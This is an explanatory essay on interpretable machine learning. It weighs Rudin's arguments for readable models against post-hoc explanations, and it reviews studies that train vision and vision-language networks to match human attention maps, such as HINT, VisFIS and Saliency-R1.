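Her claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or debt. Her own experience came from predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But because her team could read the simpler models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. Benchmarks on fixed data don't measure this benefit.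 Post-hoc methods can sometimes provide it too, as when audio maps revealed coughs that researchers had planted in "happy" clips.

COMPAS is a more famous but less convincing example. American courts use this commercial score, based on more than 130 factors, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A machine-learning method called CORELS found three rules that are about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. However, Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would apparently be readable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret model was no more accurate than a public one, but it doesn't establish that simple models are as accurate as complex ones.

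### Does a post-hoc explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so people could use the explanation instead. Any less faithful explanation must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user may not know which.

This is a good argument against surrogates, which are simple models trained to imitate complex ones. It is weaker against explanations that make a smaller claim, because these can be exactly right without reproducing the whole network. For example, one run of the network is enough to check the claim "Without the word 'iphone', this network would predict positive sentiment".

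Some defenders of post-hoc explanation rely on counterfactual explanations. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that the model would have approved the loan if their debt had been $1,000 lower. Rudin replies that many different changes might reverse the decision, and that the bank can't know which would be easiest for this applicant. This makes the explanation less useful, but not false.

Rudin's own examples also complicate the idea that a faithful explanation equals the model. A model might predict arrests from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. A surrogate that uses race might reproduce its predictions very well, but "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would misdescribe how the model works. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that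 COMPAS depended on race. A faithful explanation therefore has to match the model's computation, or at least the part it describes, as well as the outputs.

Her main complaint about salience maps is that they leave out too much. She shows maps of one photograph for the classes "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A user who saw only the "husky" map would find it reassuring. Grad-CAM produces different maps for a cat and a dog, so not every method has this problem. But the liver scans showed that even a good map leaves out how the network used its evidence.

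A partial explanation can be accurate, so the claim that "explanations must be wrong" is too strong. But any short explanation of a large network leaves most of the network out, and the reader usually can't tell whether the missing part was important.

### What a restriction costs

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction. A developer could choose any model from a large class $\mathcal H$, but agrees to consider only the subset $\mathcal H_I$ that people can interpret. If $\hat h$ is the model that training produces and $R$ is its error rate on new cases, then

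$$R(\hat h)=\underbrace{\min_{h\in\mathcal H}R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(\hat h)-\min_{h\in\mathcal H}R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. Restricting the class can never reduce this error, because every model in the smaller class was also in the larger one. The estimation error arises because training uses a limited number of examples and may pick a model other than the best one. It is often smaller in a smaller class, which has fewer models that could fit chance patterns in the data.

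As an invented example, suppose the best network has an error of 10% and the best readable model 12%. With a thousand training examples, estimation error might add 8 points for the network and 2 for the readable model, so the readable model is more accurate, with a total error of 14% against the network's 18%. With a million examples, both estimation errors nearly vanish, and the network is more accurate, with an error of about 10% against 12%. People can therefore observe a trade-off, no trade-off, or the reverse without contradicting one another.

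Learning theory puts an upper limit on the estimation error when training picks the model with the fewest errors on its examples. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\hat h)-\min_{h\in\mathcal H}R(h)\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of examples, $C$ is a constant, and $d$ measures the flexibility of the class. (It is the largest number of examples that the class could label in every possible way.) Four times as much data halves the limit. The actual error can be far below it, so the formula shows which way things move without predicting the result for any particular network.

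Restricting a model's form can also make it harder to train. Dziugaite and colleagues use rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)", which most people can read. Even when a rule of this form fits the data perfectly, no fast procedure can always find it, assuming a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true. A fast procedure does exist if the developer accepts a longer rule built from combinations of three conditions. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 64,000 such combinations, so the resulting rule may be accurate but unreadable.

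That is a worst case, and CORELS found its three rules for Broward County in under a minute. But when Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the methods that explicitly search for small models took much longer to train.

Interpreting a model after training doesn't restrict which model the developer can choose, unless the developer uses the salience maps to make that choice. Dziugaite and colleagues note that the same analysis applies if $\mathcal H_I$ is the set of networks whose highlighted regions look sensible to people.

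### Many good models

Using only interpretable models loses little accuracy if one of them is nearly as accurate as the best model of any kind. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that a trade-off arises only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

Breiman had noticed that this set is often very large. From 30 variables, an analyst can choose five in about 140,000 ways, and many of the resulting regressions may have errors within 1% of the best. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses tell different stories about the same events. If $L$ is the error on the training data and $f^*$ is the best model, the Rashomon set is

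$$\{f\in\mathcal H:\;L(f)\le L(f^*)+\epsilon\}$$

for some small tolerance $\epsilon$. Rudin argues that when this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that is simple enough to read.

Noise helps explain why the set would be large. If the outcome follows a rule exactly, a simpler rule that gives a different answer in 5% of cases loses 5 points of accuracy. If chance reverses the outcome 30% of the time, the exact rule is right in 70% of cases. Where the two rules differ, the simpler one is right 30% of the time instead of 70%, so it loses only 2 points overall. More models are then nearly as accurate as the best one.

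Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, add a mechanism that depends on the analyst's choices. As Rudin (2025) summarises it in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, noise makes models do worse on new data, so the analyst chooses a simpler class, in which a larger share of models perform about equally well.

*Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey, suggests running several very different algorithms as a rough test. If they perform alike, the Rashomon set may be large and a simple model is worth looking for. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports that accurate, simple models existed where this happened. The test can mislead, though, because the algorithms might perform alike only because they all miss the same pattern.

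One limit of this argument is that Breiman drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same effect. He argued that if thousands of models fit equally well and each gives a different list of important variables, reading one of them reveals little about the world. A readable model shows how it makes its predictions, and perhaps nothing more.

The other limit, which matters more for multimodal networks, is that a large set of good models helps only if simple models can approximate them. Rudin now restricts the argument to noisy problems and accepts that very complex networks dominate vision and language, where, as she puts it, a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. Predicting how viewers will react to a video falls between these cases. The outcome is noisy, which favours simple models, but the inputs are pixels and sound, and no short rule about individual pixels will predict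 much.

### Tables

For tabular data, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box from the records of about 10,000 loan applicants and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a readable model, which groups the factors into ten small scores and combines them into a final one. Rudin reports in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* that it was 73.8% accurate, against 73% for the best black box. Even if all 10,000 applicants had been test cases, chance could easily shift either figure by 0.4 points, so the result is best read as a tie. Rudin has also warned that researchers put more effort into their own method than into its rivals, and that could have happened here.

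The competition's first prize went to an IBM model based on only six questions. Its accuracy of 71.8% was just two points lower, but its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad risk above a randomly chosen good one, was 0.62, compared with 0.806 for the model from Rudin's team. The IBM model's extreme simplicity made it much worse at ranking risks, which the small difference in accuracy barely reflected.

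The choice of measure also mattered to Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They trained seven models to predict which Portuguese students would fail and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. They assumed that schools could tutor only a quarter of the students and tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they also measured precision in the top quarter, the share of correct predictions among the quarter of cases that a model ranked highest.

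| Task and measure | Best black box | Best readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, accuracy | 73% | 73.8% |
| Loans, AUC | 0.80 | 0.806 |
| Students, accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Students, precision in top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses, accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Houses, precision in top quarter | 85% | 78% |

Seven points is a substantial difference. If assessors inspected a quarter of the 21,613 houses, they would visit about 380 more of the right ones. But only one black-box model, the boosted-tree method XGBoost, had this advantage. The random forest scored 78%, the same as a single decision tree. The readable models were also old designs, and newer ones might have narrowed the gap.

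The most important newer design is the generalised additive model, or GAM. It replaces the coefficients of a linear model with curves:

$$\hat y=b+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

In a linear model, the predicted risk of another arrest has to change by the same amount with each year of age. A generalized additive model (GAM) can let the risk fall steeply after 20 and then level off, and anyone can see this in its curve for age. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

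In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), a GAM was almost as accurate as a black box, but much more compact models were less accurate. On 24 real data sets, the average AUC was 0.9094 for LightGBM, another boosted-tree method, and 0.9080 for the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM that builds its curves from many small trees. Two compact models with 14 to 28 times fewer fitted pieces for a person to read trailed the strongest models by 0.6 to 1.4 points on average across 40 data sets, some of them artificial.

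Because GAMs add up a separate term for each feature, they also lose accuracy when combinations of many features determine the outcome, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes. A developer can add a term for each pair of features, but the 23 features in the FICO data form 253 pairs, and each pair needs its own two-dimensional chart.

Averages can hide individual cases where a readable model is less accurate. According to an article on the business school INSEAD's website, INSEAD Knowledge, using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on almost 70% of nearly 100 data sets, but did on about 30%. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of 16 drug research tasks in which forests of decision trees beat the best readable model by a little under 5 points on average. The study describes this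 difference as modest, which seems to understate it.

Black-box models are also improving. The industry analyst AIMultiple reports that in its own benchmark, networks pre-trained on many tables now average an AUC of 89.2% on large tables of mixed data, compared with 87.6% for boosted trees. A GAM that matches XGBoost may therefore now be less accurate than the best model available.

### Do people understand the readable models?

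Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the models. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property, and showed each person one black box and one readable model. Participants had to predict the model's output for a particular student or house, and name the feature that mattered most to the model.

On average, the kind of model made no significant difference to either task. Participants found the readable models more confusing. When they saw a decision tree, many named the feature in its first question as the most important, whether or not it was. Bell and colleagues suggest that the extra information overwhelmed them.

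This is a serious reply to Rudin, because a model that is readable in principle may not help the people who use it. But the test was easy and took only about ten minutes. Everyone saw a list of the most important features, even for the black boxes, and most people could guess that a student with several past failures is likely to fail again. An auditor with a week could trace every path through the tree, which would be impossible with a large forest however long they had.

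The results don't clearly support post-hoc explanations either. One black box came with SHAP scores, and the other had no explanation of individual predictions. For houses, people predicted outputs best with the SHAP scores, but for students they did best without them.

### Pictures

An interpretable image model must first form its own features, because a photograph has no ready-made ones like the "age" or "debt" columns in a table. Designers have tried to make the later steps readable or to restrict how the network computes the features.

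Rudin favours prototype networks. These add a layer to an ordinary image network that compares each part of a photograph with prototypes, which are parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the similarities $s_k$:

$$y_c=\sum_k w_{ck}\,s_k$$

If the head has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 2, and the throat has a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 1, the score is 2.3. The network computes this sum as its final step, so the sum is a faithful explanation of that step. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black-box networks they were based on, though they are harder to train.

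But most of a prototype network is still a black box. A person can check that the network rated the two heads as similar, but not why. The rating may depend on the stripes, the colour, or the blurred leaves behind the bird. The heat map that marks the matching part can also mislead, because the numbers at one position can carry information from elsewhere in the picture. Rudin's prototype networks are complex networks with a readable last step, so she can say both that interpretable vision models need not lose accuracy and that complex networks dominate vision.

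Concept bottleneck models put named concepts in the middle. One network, $g$, predicts the concepts from the picture, and a simple model, $h$, uses only those concepts to predict the answer:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=h(\hat c)$$

Rudin describes a similar network for breast scans, which predicts what kind of edge a lesion has before it predicts whether the lesion is malignant. A radiologist who disagrees about the edge can see where the prediction went wrong. In a strict bottleneck, they can also correct the concept and get a new prediction.

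The accuracy of a strict bottleneck depends on its list of concepts. If half of the lesions with a certain edge are malignant, and only texture distinguishes them from the benign ones, a model without a concept for texture can't do better than 50% on those lesions. The developer can add concepts, but people have to label thousands of pictures for each one. Some newer designs use a language model to generate the concepts and a vision-language model to score each picture for them. This saves labour, but the meaning of each concept then depends on another black-box model.

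Even a well-chosen concept can carry information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose $g$ passes on a score between 0 and 1 for "jagged edge" instead of a yes or no. Training can then make the score 0.81 for one texture and 0.84 for another, and $h$ can learn to use the difference. Accuracy goes up because the score now also encodes texture, which the label doesn't cover.

B-cos networks change the arithmetic of the network itself. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs $x$ by weights $w$ and adds up the products. A B-cos unit fixes the length of $w$ at 1 and shrinks the result when the inputs and weights point in different directions:

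$$\text{output}=|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\;w\cdot x$$

This pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect. For any picture, the whole network also reduces to a single weighted sum of the pixels, $W(x)\,x$, so the pixel contributions in its salience map add up exactly to the output, and no separate explanation method is needed.

This map describes exactly how the network reached its answer, but it can mislead readers about how the answer would change without a certain pixel. For example, a unit with $B=2$, weights $(1,0)$ and inputs $(3,4)$ has a cosine of 0.6, so its output is $0.6\times3=1.8$. The map gives the first input a contribution of 1.8 and the second a contribution of 0. But if the second input drops to 0, the cosine rises to 1 and the output rises to 3, because the second input helps set the weights that the map uses.

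### Several modalities

The simplest interpretable design for multimodal data adds up one score per modality, like the last step of the influencer system, but it leaves out interactions between modalities. InTense, a fusion method from 2024, also includes products of the modalities' features and learns a relevance score for each modality and each interaction. People can read these scores directly from the model without having to explain it afterwards.

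Such scores would exaggerate an interaction if the whole product were counted as interaction, because a product also contains separate effects that a sum could represent, as the additive projection of the toy AND network showed. InTense therefore has to separate those effects from the interaction.

Because the modality scores are part of the model, they don't depend on how finely someone divides the picture, as post-hoc maps do. But each modality still passes through its own network before fusion, so the scores can show that the transcript mattered more than the soundtrack but not which words mattered.

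PrecWD predicts how many people will watch a video by combining a readable part for measured features, such as the video's length, with a deep network for the raw video. This protects accuracy because the deep network can use whatever the measured features miss. But the readable part's curves and coefficients explain only its own contribution, which is small if most of the prediction comes from the deep network.

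None of these designs does the job of a leading general-purpose vision-language model. A prototype network classifies birds and a concept bottleneck answers one fixed question, while a vision-language model has to read menus, compare charts and explain jokes with the same weights. A list of concepts covering all these tasks would be far too long to read. Restricting the model to one task makes a readable design possible but removes much of the reason for using a general model.

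Rudin has proposed that organisations that introduce a black-box model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. An analyst could do this for a credit-scoring model in a few days, but it is hard to say what the comparison would be for a model that answers any question about any picture.

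## What happens when a model is trained on its own maps?

Developers can also keep an ordinary network and train it to have better maps. They compute a map during training, compare it with the regions that people consider relevant, and penalise the network for any mismatch:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{map}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the error in the network's answers, $L_{\text{map}}$ is the mismatch, and $\lambda$ sets how much the mismatch counts.

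A map penalty changes the network's weights and so its predictions, whereas a post-hoc map leaves both unchanged. Accuracy can rise if the penalty steers the network away from a shortcut that fails on new data. Accuracy can fall if the network was using helpful context outside the marked region, such as a plate that makes a half-hidden fork easier to recognise.

In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) trained two models on physics problems with pictures and rewarded attention to any part of a picture that wasn't white. Adding this reward to rewards for correct answers and proper formatting lowered one model's accuracy from 18.3% to 17.1% and raised the other's from 8.5% to 9.7%. Both changes were within the normal variation between training runs.

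### Learning to point and justify

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, trained a network to explain its answers in words and by pointing to parts of the picture. They collected written explanations for about 33,000 question-answer pairs about pictures, and for 18,000 pictures of activities. Their network first answers the question. A second component then takes the picture, question and answer, produces an attention map, and uses the map to write a justification.

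The training data had no marked regions. The component learned which parts of a picture to highlight because using the relevant part improves the sentence it generates, for example when it describes waves and foam. On the questions, the rank correlation between its maps and regions outlined by people was 0.34, compared with 0.22 for the attention map that the network used to answer. On the activities, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.01.

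The explanations also helped people guess whether the network had answered correctly. Their accuracy rose from 57.5% to 70% on the questions and from 51.5% to 80.5% on the activities. But participants saw the correct answer, and the explanation could reveal the network's answer. If the correct activity was mowing a lawn and the justification described vacuuming, participants could easily tell that the network was wrong.

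The better map also shows what the network attends to when it justifies its answer, which it does after answering. An earlier version of the study, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), acknowledges that the model may attend to different evidence when it decides and when it justifies. Training the justification component can therefore improve the map without changing what the answer depends on.

### Matching human attention

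Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, applied the penalty to a map of the answer itself. Their method, HINT, uses data from an experiment in which people saw a blurred picture and sharpened parts of it until they could answer a question. The network's score for a region, $\alpha_r$, is the sum of the slopes of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that describe the region. HINT then looks for the set $S$ of all pairs of regions that the network and the people rank in opposite orders:

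$$L=\sum_{(r',r)\in S}|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r|+\lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

If people rank a skateboard above a tree, but the network gives the tree 0.5 and the skateboard 0.2, the pair adds 0.3 to the loss. (Here $\lambda$ multiplies the task error, so a larger $\lambda$ makes the map count for less.)

VQA-CP is a set of questions about pictures in which the most common answers differ between training and testing. The usual answer to "What sport...?" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a network that guesses from the question alone does badly. HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%, although the human data covered only about 6% of the questions. On an ordinary test set, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 63.4%.

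Applying the same penalty to the network's attention weights didn't help on VQA-CP, where accuracy was 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues explained that later layers can ignore the features selected by attention. When they hid regions one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.10 with attention, compared with 0.48 for the gradient scores. They concluded that HINT makes the network rely on the regions that people use.

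### The same gains from random regions

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions. They tested HINT and a related method, SCR, which penalises a network when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. In one version they reversed the human scores, so the network was trained to favour regions people had ignored. In two others they used random scores, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table shows accuracy on VQA-CP.

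| Regions that training favoured | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Those that people found relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Those that people ignored | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |
| (No map penalty) | 40.1% | 40.1% |

The human data made no difference to accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning that the extra term kept the network from fitting its training data too closely. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. "No" was a more common answer than "yes" in training but less common in the test, so a network that partly lost its bias towards "no" would do better. With HINT and the human data, accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 41% to 65%, while accuracy on questions with neither a yes-or-no nor a numerical answer hardly changed.

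To check this, they dropped the maps and added a term that pushed the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, toward zero. Applying the term to just 1% of the training data gave 48.9%.

HINT raised the maps' rank correlation with the human data from 0.01 to 0.10, but training on random regions also raised it, to between 0.05 and 0.06. Even after training on the human data, the highest-scoring region was outside the three most relevant regions for 70% of the correct answers. So the large gain in accuracy didn't come from the small improvement in the maps.

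Human marks can help with a different penalty. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, combined five terms:

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{suff}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{unc}}+\lambda_4L_{\text{align}}+\lambda_5L_{\text{inv}}$$

The second term trains the network to answer correctly when only the important regions are visible, and the third trains it to be uncertain when only the unimportant regions are visible. The fourth matches the network's gradient map to the human marks, and the fifth pushes the scores of unimportant regions to zero.

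On computer-generated pictures with rearranged answers, training with marked regions raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8%. Random marks lowered it to 33.3%, so this gain depended on marking the right regions. The pattern was the same on two sets of photographs, with smaller gains. Ying and colleagues also tested HINT's penalty, which did no better than the best training without marks.

Surprisingly, the most accurate network's maps matched the marks less well than the ordinary network's did (rank correlations of 0.23 versus 0.29). Across individual predictions, when the map was faithful, the network was more often right the more closely the map matched the marks, and it was right about 90% of the time when the match was as close as possible. When the map was unfaithful, the match was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right.

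### Rewards for vision-language models

More recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a question, software scores each one, and training makes the better ones more likely. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, add a reward for the map to the usual rewards for a correct answer and proper formatting:

$$r_{\text{map}}=\frac{\text{salience inside the marked box}}{\text{salience over the whole picture}}$$

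Their map adds up each image patch's direct contributions to the words of the answer, after routing them through the model's written reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B first on worked examples of reasoning, then with reinforcement learning on 8,080 questions with boxes. The averages in the table leave out one of their ten tests because it uses a different scale.

| Training | Average score | Share of the map inside the box |
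|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 65.1 | 19.3% |
| Worked examples | 66.0 | 23.7% |
| Worked examples and rewards, without the map reward | 67.1 | 25.3% |
| Worked examples and rewards, with the map reward | 68.6 | 30.1% |

The map reward added 1.5 points on average, but more than half of the gain came from a single test, in which models have to find the odd one out. Without that test, the average gain is about 0.8 points. More than half of the improvement in the maps came from training that didn't reward them.

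Rewarding only the map after the worked examples gave an average of 68.0, higher than rewarding correct answers and formatting without the map. Given Shrestha and colleagues' experiment, this result should be compared with one from random boxes, but Gong and colleagues don't report that comparison. In the physics experiment, the attention reward brought no gain without a reward for correct answers.

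Gong and colleagues' map did well on deletion tests, but they ran these on a model that they hadn't yet trained on its maps. They tested the trained model by adding noise to the pictures. Milder noise inside the boxes lowered the original model's accuracy by 10.0 points and the trained model's by 16.4, which suggests that the trained model relied more on those regions. They also report that noise outside the boxes hurt the trained model less, but their figures show it losing at least as much accuracy as the original. This holds even if the column headings are out of order, as they seem to be, since the printed accuracy rises with stronger noise. Because they compared the trained model with the original, any change in reliance might have come from the worked examples or the other rewards.

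*Decompose, Look, and Reason* describes a model with a separate component for looking at the picture. The model writes a smaller question about something it needs to check, the component condenses the relevant visual evidence into 32 lists of numbers, and the model continues its reasoning from there. Training rewards the component when its attention map resembles one from another vision-language model. With $r_{\text{answer}}$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $D$ for the mismatch between the two maps, the reward is

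$$r=r_{\text{answer}}+0.1\,r_{\text{answer}}\,e^{-D}$$

A correct answer scores 1.1 with a perfect map and about 1.04 with a map mismatch of 1, while a wrong answer scores 0. The model therefore can't gain by improving its map if its answers get worse.

The finished model answered 83.8% of questions correctly on a test of fine visual detail. On the same test, masking the regions the component attended to most lowered accuracy by 47.3 points, while masking random regions lowered it by 6.1, so the marked regions clearly matter for the answers. But the questions are often about one small object, and masking that object would lower the accuracy of almost any model, including one trained without the map reward.

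Removing the map reward from training lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on this test, but from 82.7% to 66.5% on a test of visual mathematics, so the reward did change the model. However, the researchers didn't mask regions for the version trained without the reward, so the 47-point drop can't show whether the reward made the model rely more on the regions its map marks.

### When only the map improves

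Training can lower the loss or raise the reward in many ways, and changing what the answer depends on may not be the easiest. The failure of the attention penalty on VQA-CP illustrates this risk. A network can learn to attend to the banana while its later layers still answer "yellow" from the question.

Maps that show shares have another weakness. In *Attend to Evidence*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) penalise a model when its attention within the picture falls outside the marked regions. The penalty, which they apply only to correct responses, raised average scores by 2.5 to 3.1 points over the same training without it. But the model can still attend less to the picture as a whole. Suppose the picture gets 30% of all attention and the marked region gets 20% of that, or 6% of the total. If training raises the region's share of the picture to 90% while the picture's share of all attention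 falls to 3%, the region gets only 2.7% of the total. The map would look far better even though the model attends to the region less than before. Nothing suggests that this happened in Hu and colleagues' models.

Gradient maps can improve in the same empty way. Let $t$ stand for a word and $v$ for a region of the picture, and suppose training produces the function

$$f(t,v)=t+0.001\sin(1000v)$$

At $v=0$, the slopes for the word and the region are both 1, so a gradient map gives them equal importance. But no change to the region can move the output by more than 0.001. A real network is unlikely to learn exactly this function, but a penalty on slopes alone doesn't rule out milder versions of it.

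Researchers could test whether a reward changed more than the map by training three copies of a model from the same starting point and on the same questions. One copy gets no map reward, one gets a reward based on the human boxes, and one gets the same reward with the boxes moved to random places. If the copy with random boxes becomes just as accurate as the one with human boxes, their gain over the copy with no map reward didn't come from using the right part of the image.

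The researchers would then cover the human boxes in new pictures, separately cover random regions of the same size, and count how many answers change for each copy of the model. They should use the human boxes rather than each copy's own map, so that every copy loses the same evidence. If covering the boxes changes 40% of the answers both with and without the map reward, the reward has improved the map but left the model's reliance on those regions about the same. If it changes 40% without the reward and 60% with it, and covering random regions has no more effect with the reward than without it, the model has come to depend more on the marked evidence.

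When only the important regions of a picture were visible, Ying and colleagues' network was 76.7% accurate, compared with 48.8% for the ordinary network. But a network trained on pictures with random regions hidden, without any human marks, reached 73.6%, so most of the improvement came from practice with incomplete pictures.
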